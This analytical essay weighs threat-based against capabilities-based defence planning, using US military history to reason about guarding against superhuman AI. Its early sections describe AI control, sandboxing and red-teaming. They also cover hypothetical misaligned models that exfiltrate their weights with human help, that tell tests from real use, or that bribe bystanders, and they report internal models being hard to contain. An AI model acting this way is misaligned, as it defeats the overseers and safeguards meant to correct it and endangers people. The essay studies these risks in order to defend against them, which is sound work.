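# Threat-based and capabilities-based planning as guides to defence against superhuman AI strategies

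## Two ways to plan for an attack, and the problem of a superhuman attacker

Threat-based planning and capabilities-based planning are two ways to decide what to build, buy and practise before an attack. In threat-based planning, the defender sizes and shapes a defence against a specified adversary in one or a few detailed scenarios. In capabilities-based planning, the defender treats the adversary and circumstances as uncertain, and looks for abilities that would work in many possible cases and fit within a budget. Both terms come from US military planning, and the Department of Defense officially adopted capabilities-based planning in 2001. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice, because they have to guard against people who would misuse their systems and against the systems themselves, some of which already outperform people at particular kinds of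 work.

To see the difference, suppose a warehouse owner learns that a burglar has robbed three of the neighbours. He works alone, breaks in through the skylight with a crowbar after midnight, and leaves within ten minutes. The owner bars the skylight, puts a sensor on the roof and pays a guard to stand by from midnight to four. The plan costs little, and the owner can test it by sending someone up a ladder with a crowbar and timing the guard's response.

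An owner with no particular burglar in mind has to plan around what any intruder must do, which is get in, reach the goods and carry them out. This owner spreads the same money over decent locks on every opening, a strongroom that takes an hour to cut open, and a stock count each morning. The skylight gets weaker bars than under the other plan, but the strongroom and stock count also help against a dishonest employee with a key, which the skylight plan didn't cover.

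The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) noted that four years after adopting capabilities-based planning, the American government still had no official definition of it. The report borrowed one from *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* by Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. Davis's definition includes uncertainty in its first clause and a budget in its last. The budget clause rules out unlimited spending on anything that might conceivably happen, so a planner who buys one ability has to go without another.

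The label "threat-based" can mislead, because all defence planning considers threats. Davis called the usual comparison between threat-based and capabilities-based planning a red herring. He objected to planning around a point scenario, meaning one fully specified war with a fixed enemy, warning time and course of events. Tagarev and Ivanova, who write on defence planning under uncertainty, make a similar distinction. They describe threat-based planning as letting a single scenario dominate decisions about forces. Where uncertainty is greater, they say, planners pick a set of scenarios and look for capabilities that meet them all. Planners can also vary the uncertain factors within each scenario, such as the enemy's speed and size and the warning time. The resulting range of circumstances is called a scenario space.

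People who plan on a point scenario often treat the enemy in it as a bounding threat, one so large that a defence adequate against it should be adequate against anything less. They usually don't expect the war to follow the scenario. A warehouse owner reasons the same way when buying a strongroom that would stop a professional gang and assuming that it will also stop a teenager. The reasoning works as long as the other dangers are smaller versions of the big one. It fails for an employee who has the key, because stronger walls don't keep that person out.

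### Who, with what means, and by which moves

A defender may know who the adversary is, what means it has, or which moves it will make. Means include tools, skill, numbers, money and access. Moves are the specific actions the adversary takes, in order, such as going in through the skylight, then down the back stairs, then out by the loading bay. A defender can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, police may know a thief's name but nothing about the next target, while a locksmith knows what drills are on sale but not who will use one.

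*Threats or Capabilities?*, a 2009 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a military example. When Dick Cheney and the senators discussed possible threats at his confirmation hearing as Secretary of Defense in March 1989, nobody mentioned Iraq, which invaded Kuwait the following year. Cheney went to war with weapons that included the F-117 stealth fighter, which came from programmes that Harold Brown had started as secretary in the late 1970s. Brown could not have known which enemy it would be used against, but stealth aircraft are harder for any enemy's radar to detect.

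A threat-based planner starts by identifying the enemy. Intelligence officers can then count its tanks and study its habits, and planners can write a scenario of how events would unfold. The scenario specifies the enemy's identity, means and moves, but the evidence for some of these is stronger than for others. The tank count may rest on photographs, while the moves are usually the planners' own guess at what a sensible enemy would do.

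A capabilities-based planner works from the means an attacker might use and does not need to know who the attacker is. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) emphasised "how an adversary might fight". The planner still has to list the kinds of move an attacker might make, which is easier than predicting the actual moves but depends on the planner's imagination. To judge whether a strongroom door is thick enough, for example, someone has to imagine ways of getting past it, and studying doors will not reveal that an attacker could come through the wall. It is harder than it sounds to follow the National Research Council committee's advice to consider adversaries who "think like us" and, even more, those who do not.

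### Whose capabilities?

The word "capability" is ambiguous because both attacker and defender have capabilities. Davis's definition refers to the defender's, which the planner provides. The 2001 review uses the word in both senses within a paragraph, first for the capabilities an adversary might employ and then for those American forces will need to defeat that adversary. *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015) takes the word to mean the enemy's capabilities, and objects that the Pentagon would now prepare for "a collection of enemy capabilities" instead of an actual enemy.

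The same procedure can involve both senses of "capabilities". Under the 2001 policy, planners looked at the capabilities adversaries had or might acquire, such as anti-satellite arms, ballistic missiles and cyber-war systems, and worked out from them which capabilities the United States needed.

When AI developers talk about capabilities, they nearly always mean what the model can do. In their policies, a capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards or a stronger argument for safety. Testing how well a model breaks into computers measures a tool that an attacker could use. The result may show that defences need strengthening, but the test doesn't strengthen them. An AI policy built on capability thresholds may therefore have less in common with a capabilities-based defence plan than their names suggest.

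AI adds a further complication because the same skill can serve both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can find them for an intruder or for the people who patch them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind plan for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count on this, expecting the monitoring of AI systems to improve as AI does.

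### Guarding against an AI system

Shah and colleagues sort harms partly by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to do harm, such as helping with a cyberattack on infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The two can occur together. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

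A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what access. A risk pathway is one specific route by which an AI system could contribute to serious harm. For a misuse threat model, Shah and colleagues ask what kinds of actor might be involved, what the AI system can do, and what the actor would do with it. These questions are close to who, means and moves.

AI control means measures to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system is trying to cause it. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a set of proposals for American defence and intelligence agencies, argues for such measures because tests can miss a misaligned model, and something should then limit what it can do. Shah and colleagues borrow an idea from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Such an insider is like a warehouse employee with a key.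 The owner cannot lock him out, because he has work to do inside, but can decide which rooms the key opens, watch the loading bay and count the stock.

In red-teaming, people or AI systems play the adversary to find weaknesses in a defence. A real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can, so Shah and colleagues would give a red team extra advantages when it tests safeguards against misuse, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings. They also want the team to work separately from the people who built the safeguards, since colleagues tend to share blind spots.

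Containment means limiting what an AI system, or a thief who wants its weights, can reach. A common form is the sandbox, an isolated environment where a model can run and any damage it does is kept from spreading. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists sandboxing among the techniques of AI control, and in practice the terms "containment" and "AI control" overlap a good deal.

In 2001, the Pentagon did not know who would attack, but thought it could anticipate the means of attack. A company guarding against its own model knows who the attacker would be, because it trained the model and holds all its parameters. It can also test the model's means of attack, though imperfectly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did before, so dangerous abilities could go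 unnoticed. The model's moves are even harder to know than its means. With misuse, the company is closer to the Pentagon's position, because the attacker could be anyone who gains access to an account.

### What makes a strategy superhuman

A superhuman strategy is a plan that achieves its goal better than the best human planners could with the same means. A defender facing an agent that can produce such plans may be unable to hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind, a condition called cognitive uncontainability. The classic cause is the agent's greater skill. The argument is that anyone who could foresee a stronger chess player's every move could play just as well.

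Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which the agent uses facts the planner lacks to devise a strategy that the planner would not recognise as good even after glimpsing it. For example, someone in the eleventh century could have understood a proposal to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they did not know the physics. A guard who lacked the relevant knowledge could similarly inspect a plan of attack and approve it.

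Superhuman skill and unpredictability do not always go together. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. In a richer domain, a program can be less competent than a person overall and still surprise everyone, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. Many stories about algorithms doing odd things fit that description. The tic-tac-toe player is also predictable only while it is limited to moves on the board. If it could turn its circuits into a radio, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

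An agent may also be superhuman in one domain and ordinary in another. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI abilities as "jagged", because systems that could answer expert questions in mathematics and science still struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks. An attack on a company's network may require finding a flaw, moving through the network without raising an alarm, and perhaps persuading an employee to approve a request. A model could be better than any human at finding the flaw but bad at persuading the employee. That weakness could protect the company only if the attack depended on the employee's approval.

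Shah and colleagues plan for AI systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work, but warn that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer widens.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI models are improving quickly at long technical tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In METR's original plot, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November and reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the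 original ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do less well at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

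AI is also speeding up AI development, which shortens the time a defender has to prepare. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation of the company that it had already met the threshold.

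The strongest models are not public. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. That is superhuman work in one domain, but *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its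 own use of its models.

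## The two-war standard of the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, the United States sized its armed forces to fight two large regional wars at nearly the same time, one against Iraq and the other against North Korea. Planners had used the same method since the tenure of Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. They chose a bounding threat, wrote it up as one or two point scenarios, and set the required forces at what would win those scenarios. Davis calls the method "a trick, a shortcut" that served reasonably well for many years.

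The shortcut worked because the Soviet Union was such a varied threat. It could challenge the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in most parts of the world, so the forces meant to meet it included almost every kind. Preparations for a Soviet attack could therefore be useful against other enemies. Aspin (1993), in *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, the defence plan he issued as Secretary of Defense, gave the 1991 Gulf War as an example. The United States and its partners drove Iraq out of Kuwait mostly from bases that dated from the 1980s, when planners expected a Soviet invasion through Iran.

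### AirLand Battle and the study of one enemy

Having the same enemy for decades also gave American officers time to study it. While the US Army was fighting in Vietnam, the Soviet army developed weapons and doctrine for defeating NATO's mechanised forces in Europe. By the 1970s American officers could read Soviet doctrine, count the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact's divisions and see where they were stationed. They expected a larger force to attack with massed armour in successive waves, or echelons, with fresh divisions replacing the leading ones as they wore out.

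The Army's first answer was Active Defense, the doctrine in its 1976 field manual. Units would shift between defensive positions and use precision weapons to wear the attackers down. Many officers disliked it because it seemed to let the Soviet army choose where the main fight would be, according to The National Interest's *AirLand Battle*. The U.S. Army's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle* reports that critics also thought the Army's historical strength lay in attacking.

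AirLand Battle, which the Army adopted in its 1982 manual and revised in 1986, was a plan to attack the Soviet force throughout its depth. The U.S. Army's *AirLand battle emerges* presents it as an answer specifically to Soviet offensive doctrine. If an attack depends on a second wave arriving on time, aircraft and missiles that delay that wave on the roads can help the defender as much as tanks at the front. The same strikes would achieve much less against an enemy that did not fight in waves.

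The doctrine also affected what the services bought and how they trained. In the 1980s they developed a radar aircraft, JSTARS, to find columns far behind the front, and a long-range missile, ATACMS, to hit them. At the National Training Center in the California desert, visiting American units fought mock battles against a resident force that resembled a Soviet regiment and used Soviet tactics. Commanders who lost could find out why and try again.

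*Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, says the Army took thirteen years and three manuals to get its doctrine "right enough". Kaufman argues in *Continuity and Evolution* that the historical record does not support the usual story that the Army rejected the 1976 manual and chose a different path. On either account, the Army could keep correcting its doctrine because the enemy stayed much the same.

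The Army never used AirLand Battle against the Warsaw Pact, but it used the doctrine against Iraq in 1991 and won quickly. In *American Strategy*, an Army War College study, Metz (2000) notes that it was not difficult to switch from planning against the Soviet military to planning against an enemy that the Soviets had trained and equipped. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that a doctrine designed for one enemy can work against another that fights in a similar way, but much weaker evidence that it can work against enemies that fight differently.

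### Two scenarios in place of one

The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, which removed the bounding threat. Aspin ordered a review of American defence "from the bottom up" in March 1993 and published the results that October. His planners looked at several scenarios but concentrated on two: an attack by a rearmed Iraq on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and a North Korean attack on South Korea.

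Both scenarios assumed much the same kind of war. A heavily armoured enemy would invade a neighbour whose forces it outnumbered, with little warning and with most American forces still at home. The Americans would rush to the region and halt the invasion, build up their strength while wearing down the enemy's, launch a counteroffensive, and leave a smaller force to keep the peace. Aspin expected such an aggressor to have 400,000 to 750,000 people under arms, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks, 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft and up to 1,000 Scud-class missiles, some possibly with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads.

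The planners used these assumptions to work out a "building block" of forces for one war. Two wars required twice as many of most types of unit. The table compares the doubled block with the force Aspin planned for 1999.

| | One war | Two wars | Planned for 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army divisions | 4–5 | 8–10 | 10 active, 5 or more reserve |
| Air Force fighter wings | 10 | 20 | 13 active, 7 reserve |
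| Heavy bombers | 100 | 200 | up to 184 |
| Aircraft carriers | 4–5 | 8–10 | 11 active, 1 reserve |

The number of fighter wings exactly matches what the two wars required. There are fewer bombers than required, and Aspin expected some scarce aircraft, including the B-2 bomber, to move from the first war to the second. There are more carriers than required because the Navy also wanted to keep ships near Europe, the Gulf and East Asia in peacetime.

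Aspin gave two reasons to plan for two wars. A country that could fight only one would tempt a second aggressor to attack while its forces were busy. Forces for two wars would also be a hedge against a single enemy that turned out to be stronger than expected. The second reason would apply to almost any enemy, not just Iraq or North Korea.

Money also affected the choice. *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) reports that Aspin had announced a large budget cut before anyone calculated its effect on the forces. Another article in the magazine reports that the first analysis called for more forces than the budget could cover. The Pentagon then floated a cheaper plan, "win-hold-win", in which American forces would win one war while holding the line in the other, but dropped it under criticism. Aspin returned to two wars, still without enough money for them.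 *The Bottom-Down Review*, also in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that Representative Ike Skelton said the plan failed "simple, third-grade arithmetic" and doubted that the forces could respond quickly to even one of the wars.

### The 1997 review

The Department of Defense kept the two-war standard in its first Quadrennial Defense Review, published in May 1997, but tested it more thoroughly. Its analysts modelled overlapping wars in Korea and the Gulf in 2006. They varied the enemy's use of chemical and biological weapons, the amount of warning, the size of the American force, and how much of that force was busy elsewhere when the first war began. In the basic version, a slightly smaller force than the existing one could win without much more risk. The analysts judged that the United States needed a larger force if the enemy used chemical weapons or the warning was shorter.

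This was much broader than a single point scenario, but the enemies and places were still fixed. The department also modelled a war set in 2014 against an unnamed great power that threatened a fictitious country. The main conclusion changed little. The United States would keep ten active Army divisions, twelve carriers and about twenty fighter wings, but cut active personnel from 1.45 million to 1.36 million by 2003.

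The same review predicted that smaller operations, such as peacekeeping, limited strikes and evacuations, would be the most frequent challenge for American forces through 2015. War games and studies showed that even small operations strained the forces if they lasted long, and that transport was often in the wrong places when a major war began. The National Defense Panel, a group of outside experts, welcomed this wider view of the dangers, but its assessment, published by the Department of Defense, found too little connection between the strategy and the decisions about forces and equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *A Military Strategy That Doesn't Add Up* called the ability to fight two wars a "pretense". Flournoy (2001), in *QDR 2001*, reported that the gap between strategy and resources had reached an estimated $30 billion to $50 billion a year by 2001.

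### What American forces did from 1993 to 2003

Neither scenario happened as written. North Korea did not invade the South. Iraq came closest in October 1994, when it moved troops towards Kuwait, but it pulled back after the United States rushed forces to the Gulf.

American forces were still busy. In October 1993, the month of Aspin's report, eighteen American soldiers and hundreds of Somalis, perhaps thousands, died in a battle in Mogadishu during a mission that had begun as famine relief. About 20,000 American troops went into Haiti in 1994 to restore its elected president, and a similar number went to Bosnia from late 1995 to enforce a peace agreement. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo and then sent in peacekeepers. American aircraft patrolled parts of Iraq's airspace throughout the decade.

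Aspin had planned for operations of this kind. His planning figure for a large one was 50,000 people, with three divisions, a Marine brigade and one or two carriers. But he expected to take most of them from the forces meant for the big wars, given suitable training. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1993), published about two weeks before the Mogadishu battle, argued that Bosnia and Somalia were better guides to the future than another Gulf or Korean war, and that forces adequate for big wars might not be adequate for civil wars and anarchy. The 1997 finding about long, small operations partly supports this. A force large enough to defeat Iraq could easily match a militia's firepower but still run short of rested troops and the right specialists.

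The United States fought two overlapping wars soon after the decade ended. In October 2001 it used air power, special forces and Afghan allies to attack the Taliban government in Afghanistan, which had sheltered the organisers of the September 11 attacks. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq and took Baghdad in about three weeks. Iraq was one of the two enemies in the plan, but this time the United States was the invader and chose when to start.

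The plan most underestimated the forces needed after a war. Aspin's scenarios ended with a postwar force of a division or less on the ground, one or two fighter wings, a carrier group and some special operations units, but the United States kept more than 100,000 troops in Iraq for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010* (2010) points out that such long operations need a very large standing force so that units can take turns, even when fewer troops are in the field than in a major war.

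A plan may be sound even if the war it prepares for never happens. Aspin wrote that "we most often deter the conflicts that we plan for" and fight the ones we do not anticipate. If that is right, the plan may be part of the reason Korea stayed quiet, and the events of 1994 in the Gulf fit the idea well. But the argument can justify planning for almost any scenario, since a war that never comes looks the same whether the plan deterred it or nobody intended to start it. The argument also offers no help to the forces that had to fight the unanticipated wars.

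### Had planners already changed their method?

Metz, writing a year before the official change to capabilities-based planning in 2001, thought that much of the change had already happened. In his account, American strategists decided in the early 1990s to use wars like the Gulf War as the standard for shaping their forces, and to move from mainly threat-based methods to capabilities-based ones.

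The two-war standard had some features of capabilities-based planning. Aspin called his scenarios illustrative and said that neither was a prediction. One of his charts placed an unnamed "Country X" beside Iraq and North Korea, and his estimate of enemy strength described a type of aggressor rather than a particular army. In 1997 the Department of Defense wrote that the military "must be a capabilities-based force", able to do more than meet the threats the department had already identified.

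Davis reads the same decade differently. He thinks Aspin kept the old shortcut in use, because the Pentagon soon treated the two wars as a new bounding threat despite the report's cautions. The Congressional Research Service likewise concluded that the reviews of 1990 and 1993 mostly gave reasons for keeping a smaller Cold War force. In testimony to Congress that Metz describes, Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives complained that even the fear of a short delay in deployment came from plans for defending Europe.

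Davis has the stronger argument, at least on how the Pentagon sized the force. The language of the reviews had become more flexible, but the Pentagon still based the number of divisions and fighter wings on the requirement to fight two wars. Even Metz describes Desert Storm, the American campaign against Iraq in 1991, as the planning template for major wars.

### What a detailed scenario is good for

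The two-war plan was specific enough to check. Skelton could add up the forces and say that they did not cover the task, and planners could do the same for each phase of a war. They rated the existing force only "fair" against a sudden Iraqi invasion, and could list what was missing: heavy units near enough to help, equipment stored in the region, and weapons for stopping tanks and missiles. They then proposed storing equipment for three heavy brigades, two sets on land and one on ships that could sail to either the Gulf or Korea. They could not have worked out how many sets to buy from a general instruction to be ready for regional aggression.

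Despite his criticism, Davis accepts that serious planning needs this kind of concreteness. He adds that people think harder and more inventively about a problem when the scenario is real or obviously close to real.

He complains that planners suppress uncertainty to get it. Someone has to choose the warning time, the forces on each side, the day deployment begins and the day fighting starts. After a few years of briefings and budgets, these choices can start to look like facts. In the 1997 results, changing the warning time alone changed the size of force that the analysts thought necessary.

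In the 1990s planners tried to leave a margin for error by assuming that Iraq and North Korea had larger forces than either seemed likely to have, which is the natural way to be cautious with a bounding threat. This made the test harder, but the enemy was still an invading army. Planners could not have learned how many soldiers it takes to occupy Iraq by adding more Iraqi tanks to the scenario.

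## The 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review

In 1999 Congress made the Quadrennial Defense Review a permanent duty of the Department of Defense, with the next one due by 30 September 2001. Donald Rumsfeld, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2001, used that review to replace the two-war standard and make capabilities-based planning official policy. The department issued the report on the day it was due, although *Defense Department Sends Strategy Review to Congress* (Kellerhals, 2001) gives the date as 1 October.

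Nineteen days earlier, the terrorist group al-Qaeda had hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Rumsfeld wrote in the foreword that the department had "largely completed" the review by then, and the timetable supports this claim. According to *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), he approved the study teams' instructions on 22 June, most teams had to finish by mid-July, and a draft existed on the day of the attacks. Officials then added references to the attacks. According to RAND's after-action report for the military's Joint Staff, the attacks also cut short the planned final stage of the process.

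The published text is therefore a poor guide to what planners expected before 11 September, at least on terrorism. Rumsfeld and his officials' public statements from that summer are better evidence, because nobody could revise them afterwards.

### The argument and its main premise

In the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Department of Defense says the United States cannot know with confidence which country, group of countries or non-state actor will threaten it decades from now. It can, however, anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use to coerce its neighbours, deter the United States from helping its allies, or attack Americans directly. The Department therefore argues for capabilities-based planning, in which planners focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be or where the war might happen, and work out what American forces would need to defeat it.

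The conclusion depends on the second step, the premise that planners can anticipate an adversary's means. The first step is only that planners don't know who the enemy will be, which doesn't make the enemy's weapons any easier to predict. If planners cannot anticipate the means either, they cannot follow an instruction to plan for how an adversary might fight.

In June, Rumsfeld (2001) told the Senate in *Prepared Testimony of U.S. Secretary of Defense Donald H. Rumsfeld* that it was hard to know who would threaten the country, or where or when, but "less difficult to anticipate how". He gave Iran as one example of how unpredictable enemies are, since it was a key American ally in the mid-1970s and was in the middle of an anti-Western revolution a few years later. To show that means are more predictable, he noted that the number of countries known to have ballistic missiles had risen from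 nine in 1972 to twenty-eight, and the number with known nuclear weapons programmes from five to twelve.

This makes some sense. A missile programme takes years, needs factories and test flights that satellites can see, and looks much like other missile programmes. A friendly government can turn hostile much faster.

But some of the same history counts against the premise. Rumsfeld reminded the senators that aeroplanes did not exist at the start of the twentieth century but were deciding battles by the Second World War. He also said that the arrival of atomic weapons "had shocked the world". Both were new means of fighting, and they would have surprised a capabilities-based planner as badly as the Iranian revolution surprised a threat-based one. Rumsfeld added that other countries were developing dangerous capabilities that the United States did not know about and might not discover until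 they were in service.

The Department of Defense stated the premise with varying confidence in the report. In the chapter on risk, it wrote that the types of military capability future adversaries will use "can be identified and understood". It was more cautious in the chapter on transformation, where it allowed that some means might come as a surprise. In the opening chapter, it doubted that it could predict how well other states would exploit new military technology, or how quickly adversaries would acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

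These statements are compatible if planners can foresee the kinds of weapon but not when they will arrive or how skilfully an enemy will use them. But that premise is much weaker, and a planner who has to decide how many missile interceptors to buy, and by when, needs to know more than that missiles are spreading.

Rumsfeld later explained the policy using a burglar analogy. According to *Rumsfeld Says*, a Pentagon news story on DVIDS, he said that a homeowner can't know who will break in or when, but does know that the burglar might pick the lock, and so needs a good deadbolt on the front door.

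### Four regions and any two wars

The review contained a new force-planning construct, the list of tasks that determines how large the armed forces must be. The Department of Defense put the defence of the United States first. Forces would protect the population, territory and critical infrastructure, run air and missile defences, and help civil authorities after disasters. Rumsfeld had also put this first in his June testimony, but he left it out when he described the construct to reporters on 3 August, according to the department's transcript, *DoD News Briefing Secretary of Defense Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2001).

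The next task was to deter attacks in four regions: Europe, Northeast Asia, the Middle East and Southwest Asia, and the "East Asian littoral", which runs from south of Japan through Australia and into the Bay of Bengal. Under the plans of the 1990s, most American troops would have had to rush to a war from the United States. The department now wanted the forces already in each region to eventually be able to defeat an attack with only modest reinforcement.

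Europe was largely at peace, apart from the Balkans. In the Middle East, several states were seeking weapons that could keep American forces out. Along the East Asian littoral, distances were vast and American bases few, so the department wanted more access agreements and more long-range weapons. *The QDR Goes to War* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2001) reports that the review called for the Navy to base more warships in the Asia-Pacific region, and that the Air Force would look for bases around the Indian Ocean and the Persian Gulf.

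If deterrence failed, American forces had to be able to defeat attacks in any two theatres at overlapping times. In one, the President could order a decisive victory, including regime change or occupation. In the other, Rumsfeld told reporters in August, American forces would "repel the aggression". This resembled "win-hold-win", a plan the Pentagon had floated and dropped in 1993, although the department denied planning for fewer than two wars. The more important change was that the two wars no longer had to be in Korea and the Gulf.

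The last task was a limited number of smaller operations. The planners of the 1990s had expected to draw most of the troops for these from the forces meant for big wars. The department now promised to count the smaller operations when sizing the force, and to provide enough extra units to rotate troops through them.

The Department of Defense described the whole change as a move from "optimizing" for two particular conflicts to building a portfolio of capabilities. An investor who doesn't know which company will do best spreads the money among several, and accepts a lower return than someone who picked the right one. Forces built as a portfolio should likewise do somewhat worse in a Korean war than forces of the same cost built for Korea, but better in wars that planners hadn't singled out.

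The forces hardly changed. The department kept ten active Army divisions and twelve aircraft carriers, as in 1997, and added no divisions for the option to occupy a country. It judged that this force could carry out the new strategy with moderate risk, but that some combinations of wars and smaller operations would involve high risk. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, called the review "full of decisions deferred". Brookings' *Rumsfeld's Revolution at Defense* describes the review as similar to its 1997 predecessor, with an introduction reframed around the war on terrorism.

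Auditors at GAO found that the department had based its estimate of the forces it needed mainly on existing war plans and military judgement, and had looked mostly at near-term threats. The department replied that the auditors seemed to be advocating threat-based planning. The auditors answered that they had only examined the threats and scenarios the department itself had used. They were right, so the department still relied heavily on the old method to plan the first force under its new policy.

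In both June and August, Rumsfeld had allowed for such a mixture by proposing threat-based planning for the near term, when planners can identify threats reasonably well, and capabilities-based planning for the longer term. In the foreword he wrote more simply of a shift from a "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one.

### Four kinds of risk

Rumsfeld also wanted the department to compare dangers that it had been handling separately. A senior defence official told Garamone (2001), in *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*, that planners had looked almost exclusively at operational risk, the risk of lacking the forces for current war plans. The review added three more:

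- Force management risk is the danger of wearing out people and equipment. The department decided to set limits on time away from home, because by the time recruitment and retention figures show a problem it is too late to prevent it.
- Future challenges risk is the danger of lacking what a later and less familiar enemy would require.
- Institutional risk is the danger that waste and poor management will use up money and lose public support.

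The official wanted these risks to "compete with one another" so that leaders would make the trade-offs deliberately. For instance, a new fighter programme might reduce future challenges risk but increase force management risk by taking money from barracks repairs.

The Department of Defense pointed out that an enemy with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and missiles to deliver them, endangers American forces however many there are. New defences and new ways of fighting would help more against such an enemy than extra divisions, yet a larger force is the obvious remedy when planners consider only operational risk. The case also counts against relying on a bounding threat.

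### Six goals and the means they answer

The review called for "transformation", meaning changes in weapons, organisation and ways of fighting that make older methods obsolete. Rumsfeld did not want to transform everything at once. He told the Senate that only 13 per cent of the German army had been transformed when it carried out the Blitzkrieg. His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, said he would consider the American force radically altered if 10 or 20 per cent of it changed.

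The Department of Defense set six goals for this work. The table lists each goal with the enemy means the report links to it and some of the planned responses.

| Goal | Enemy means | Planned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the homeland and bases abroad | Terrorism, missiles, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Layered missile defences, protective equipment, emergency support teams |
| Protect information systems and attack the enemy's | Attacks on computer networks, directed-energy weapons | Network defence and attack, electronic warfare |
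| Get forces into distant regions and keep them there | Missile strikes on ports and airfields, air defences, submarines, mines | Long-range attack, protection for transport aircraft |
| Deny enemies a safe refuge | Mobile missiles, remote terrain, hidden bunkers, civilian shields | Constant surveillance, precision weapons, unmanned aircraft |
| Protect space systems | Ground-based lasers, jamming, very small satellites | Better tracking of objects in space |
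| Link all the services in one information network | None named | Shared communications, jam-resistant data links |

The first five rows follow the review's argument, in which planners anticipate a means of attack and then look for something to counter it. The sixth starts from American technology, which the department thought could connect scattered forces and give them a common picture of the battlefield.

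Planners can start from the enemy's capabilities and then work out which American ones are needed to counter them. But in the strategy chapter, the Department of Defense also told planners to focus on "emerging opportunities", such as remote sensing and long-range precision strike, that could give American forces an advantage. This third use of "capabilities" doesn't require planners to anticipate an enemy's means.

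Readers have interpreted the review in different ways. The Air & Space Forces Association described preparing for dangerous capabilities, whoever might have them. The Heritage Foundation's *A Congressional Guide to Defense Transformation* described capabilities-based planning as developing new American military capabilities that were not tied to specific threats and pushed the limits of what technology and organisation could achieve. When Rumsfeld explained the idea to reporters in August, he spoke of the capabilities "our country will need".

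Each reading has a drawback. A plan that starts from the enemy's means assumes that planners can anticipate those means, but it lets them tell when they have enough. They can stop buying anti-submarine weapons when they can deal with the submarines they expect. A plan that starts from American opportunities doesn't need that assumption, and an unforeseen attack would not show it to be mistaken. But there is always another opportunity, so only the budget limits what planners buy. The department used both kinds of reasoning and never said which should take priority when they supported competing spending.

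### The September attacks as a test

Before 11 September, officials already listed terrorism among the means adversaries might use. In June, Rumsfeld gave the Senate examples of how adversaries would threaten the country. The first was that open borders made it easy for terrorists to strike at Americans "where they live and work", followed by cyber-attacks, advanced conventional weapons and ballistic missiles. A day earlier, the official who spoke to Garamone had also named terrorism, along with missiles, cyberwarfare and efforts to keep American forces out of a region.

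Such a list included the September attacks if an entry as general as "terrorism at home" counts, but neither man mentioned hijackers flying airliners into office buildings.

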